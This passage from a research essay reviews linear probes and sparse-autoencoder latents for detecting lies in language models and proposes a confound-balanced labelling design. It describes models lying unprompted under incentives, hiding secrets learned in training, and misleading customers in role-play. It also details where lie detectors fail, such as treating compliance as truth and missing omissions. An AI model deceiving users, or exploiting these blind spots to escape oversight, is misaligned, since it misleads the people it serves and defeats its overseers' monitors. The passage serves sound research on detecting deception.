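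For refusal, Goyal and colleagues used harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They grouped the prompts into three classes by Llama's probability of refusing them, then had the encoder extract two concepts without labels for the kind of prompt. In the resulting plot, the kinds of prompt differ along one axis at a time. The researchers interpret the axes as harmfulness and topic.

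These names come from inspecting the plot. The researchers did not change either coordinate inside the model to test whether doing so affected refusal. They also chose the number of concepts, two, and the loss requires the encoder to use both, so the number is not a finding. A single graded tendency to refuse might also have come out as two axes.

Behaviour labels keep the analyst's own idea of harm out of training, but they cannot keep out the analyst's idea of deception, because someone has to decide which answers are deceptive before labelling them.

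### Lies with and without an instruction

The usual solution is to tell the model to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 scenarios in which a user asks an assistant about a sensitive fact it has been given. Each scenario has a truthful and a deceptive reply. Each detector is a linear probe on the middle layer, applied at the last token of the reply. On replies the models wrote themselves, the detectors had an AUC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B.

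Most of the deceptive replies came from a model with an added instruction to deceive, but some came without one. The researchers measured how often a deceptive reply got a higher score than the truthful reply to the same scenario. For prompted deception, this paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For unprompted deception it was much lower:

| Model | Detector trained on the model's own replies | Detector trained on the dataset's replies |
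|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the detector flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's.

This doesn't show in the overall scores because few of the lies were unprompted, 271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. A detector that separated prompted lies perfectly and guessed on unprompted ones would have an overall AUC of 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger, almost exactly what the researchers measured.

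Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the gap as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle, and many work by omission or euphemism. In one scenario, the reply labelled deceptive admits that explosives passed through a checkpoint, in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the detector's scores for the two differ by less than 0.01. The detector may fail because the lie is subtle, because nobody asked the model to lie, or because the label is doubtful, and we cannot tell which from these data.

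The deception labels depend on the judge's prompt. Researchers had a language model judge the same 200 replies by the smaller Llama model using two prompts. The judge labelled 23.5 per cent of the replies deceptive with one prompt and 30.0 per cent with the other. The verdicts differed on 27 replies, of which a human annotator considered 9 deceptive, 11 truthful and 7 ambiguous.

### Lie detectors under role-play

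In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say that a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant persona consistently answers, even if it is playing a character who believes otherwise. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models, half given as an assistant and half as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight earlier probes.

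In the first test, each response followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false response after the character's prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual link between truth and a possible confound:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the conversation rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer the more probable one.
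- For persona belief, the system prompt described a character who privately believes something false but need not say so.
- For compliance, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for instance, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table shows the AUC on Llama for probes trained on different data. Values near 0 mean the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

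| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
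| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Nearly all of them classified compliance as truth, including the DolusChat probe, which had performed well under a shared prompt. The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues used true and false statements, some of them negated, and added questions with system prompts that instruct the model to answer wrongly. They labelled each answer as factually correct or incorrect, so obeying the prompt no longer coincided with telling the truth.

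Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because the researchers built the training data with those confounds in mind. The score of 0.976 on characters that weren't in its training data is better evidence. But the researchers don't think their list of confounds is complete. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under a shared prompt.

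Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect statements that contradict the model's default beliefs, which is different from detecting deception. It would flag a false line in a play the user requested, and it could miss a true statement chosen to mislead.

### Different kinds of lie

Sparse latents might separate deception from its surroundings better than raw activations do. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 latents at about two thirds of the model's depth. They trained probes with 1,000 examples from DolusChat and evaluated them on four other kinds of lie. The AUC of the simplest probe, logistic regression, was:

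| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender after training to keep it secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The latents did no better than the raw activations, and neither transferred well. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the score for lies that deny hazardous knowledge fell to between 0.13 and 0.14, so the probe usually gave these lies lower deception scores than the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such lies in the opposite way to plain fabrications. The compliance confound offers a simpler explanation. Safety training also favours denying hazardous knowledge, so a probe that detects compliance rather than truth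 would rate the denial as honest.

They also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best choice varied with the test set and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar result. Across ten datasets, the best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised this to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose.

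A secret that a model learned in training can be harder to detect than one in its prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors on models that hide the user's gender. When the secret was in the prompt of Qwen 3.5 27B, a detector based on a follow-up question had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, but it did worse on models trained to keep the secret. Two other detectors did poorly in both conditions.

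### What a deception latent would inherit

A short literature search found no study that trains a reserved latent or a seeded component on refusal or deception and then tests its causal role. AlignSAE (Yang et al.) uses the most similar method, but its labels are for relations such as birth city. *LatentGuard*, a 2025 paper about steering refusal through latents that is cited in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), may be an exception.

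A reserved latent is in effect a probe, so with the same labels it should inherit the confounds seen in the probe results. Suppose that falsehood adds a vector f to an activation and an instruction to lie adds a vector i, both of length 1 and at right angles. If every lie in the training data is prompted and no honest example contains such an instruction, the difference in means is f + i. Measured along this direction, a prompted lie has a coefficient of 1 and an ordinary honest reply has 0. An unprompted lie and an honest reply from a model that disobeyed an instruction to lie both have a coefficient of ½, so no threshold can separate them.

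Like the mixture of deception and secrecy, this direction could pass a steering test, because adding f + i also adds the trace of an instruction to lie, which the model may well follow. But the latent might play no part when the model lies without being told to. This is a more specific version of the concern that Claude 3 Sonnet's deception latents might reflect only knowledge of deception. Shuffling labels would not reveal the problem, so the analyst has to remove the correlation from the examples.

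### A labelling design for deception

In this example, an assistant at a delivery company can see that a parcel is lost. The target label is whether its reply is meant to give the real user a false belief. Three other properties can vary independently of that intent: whether the reply contradicts the record, whether the model is playing a role, and whether someone has told it to say something false. Each of their eight combinations can occur with or without the intent to mislead, which gives sixteen cases. In the table, "Anna" is a human name the assistant uses with real customers. The eight cases marked T are for training, and the other eight are for testing.

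| False | Role | Told to say something false | Not meant to mislead | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Says that the parcel is lost (T) | Says only that it left the warehouse on time |
| Yes | No | No | Jokes that parcels never get lost | Says it is on its way, to avoid a complaint (T) |
| No | Yes | No | As Anna, says it is lost | As Anna, says only that it left on time (T) |
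| No | No | Yes | Disobeys and says it is lost | Says only that it left on time (T) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Says it is on its way, as a clerk in the user's story (T) | As Anna, lies without being told to |
| Yes | No | Yes | Writes a false sample notice for a user who knows it is false (T) | Lies to the customer as told |
| No | Yes | Yes | As Anna, disobeys and says it is lost (T) | As Anna, says only that it left on time |
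| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lies as a clerk in a story, as the user directs | As Anna, lies to the customer as told (T) |

In the eight training cases, half of the false replies are meant to mislead, and so are half of the true ones. The same holds for role-play and for instructions. A latent that detected only one of these properties would classify four cases correctly, and one that detected any two would do no better. All three together determine the label, because a training reply is meant to mislead exactly when an odd number of falsehood, role-play and instructions is present. A linear rule based on these properties can classify at most six cases correctly, but a more flexible encoder could learn the pattern. The test cases reverse the pattern, so an encoder that had learned it would get all eight wrong.

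The test cases also show which confound a latent has learned. For falsehood, the analyst compares the joke with the misleading remark about the warehouse. For role-play, she compares Anna's honest reply with her unprompted lie. For instructions, the key cases are the assistant that disobeys and the one that lies as told. She should report each comparison separately, since an average could again hide a failure on the rare cases. The test set should also cover other subjects, such as medical appointments or software faults, because a latent could otherwise succeed by detecting lost parcels.

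The analyst also needs cases of honest mistakes. If the record wrongly shows that the parcel is on its way, a reply that repeats this is false but not deceptive. The analyst can establish what the model represents as true with von Klinski and colleagues' check, which samples five answers under a neutral prompt and keeps only questions that the model consistently gets right. Here she would include the delivery record in the neutral prompt.

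Intent is the hardest property to label. The model must have written the reply itself, because a lie written by someone else is no evidence of the model's intent. The analyst can then vary the incentive. Suppose the model hides the loss in 60 per cent of its replies when complaints count against it, and in 5 per cent when they don't. The incentive then accounts for roughly 55 of every 60 replies that hide the loss, though the analyst can't tell which 55. The training data should also include honest replies written under the same incentive, because otherwise the latent could learn to recognise the incentive instead of the deception.

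For the causal test, the researcher can pair a run in which the model lies unprompted with one in which it answers the same question honestly under the same incentive. Copying the component from the honest run into the lying run should make the model more honest, but the effect should be no larger than that of copying the whole state. Copying the component from the run with the story about the clerk should not make the model mislead a real customer.

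The poor transfer between kinds of lie suggests that the model may have no single variable that passes all of these tests. If so, it would be wrong to train one latent called "deception". The same table then provides labels for four latents (falsehood, role-play, instruction and intent), which the analyst can test separately.
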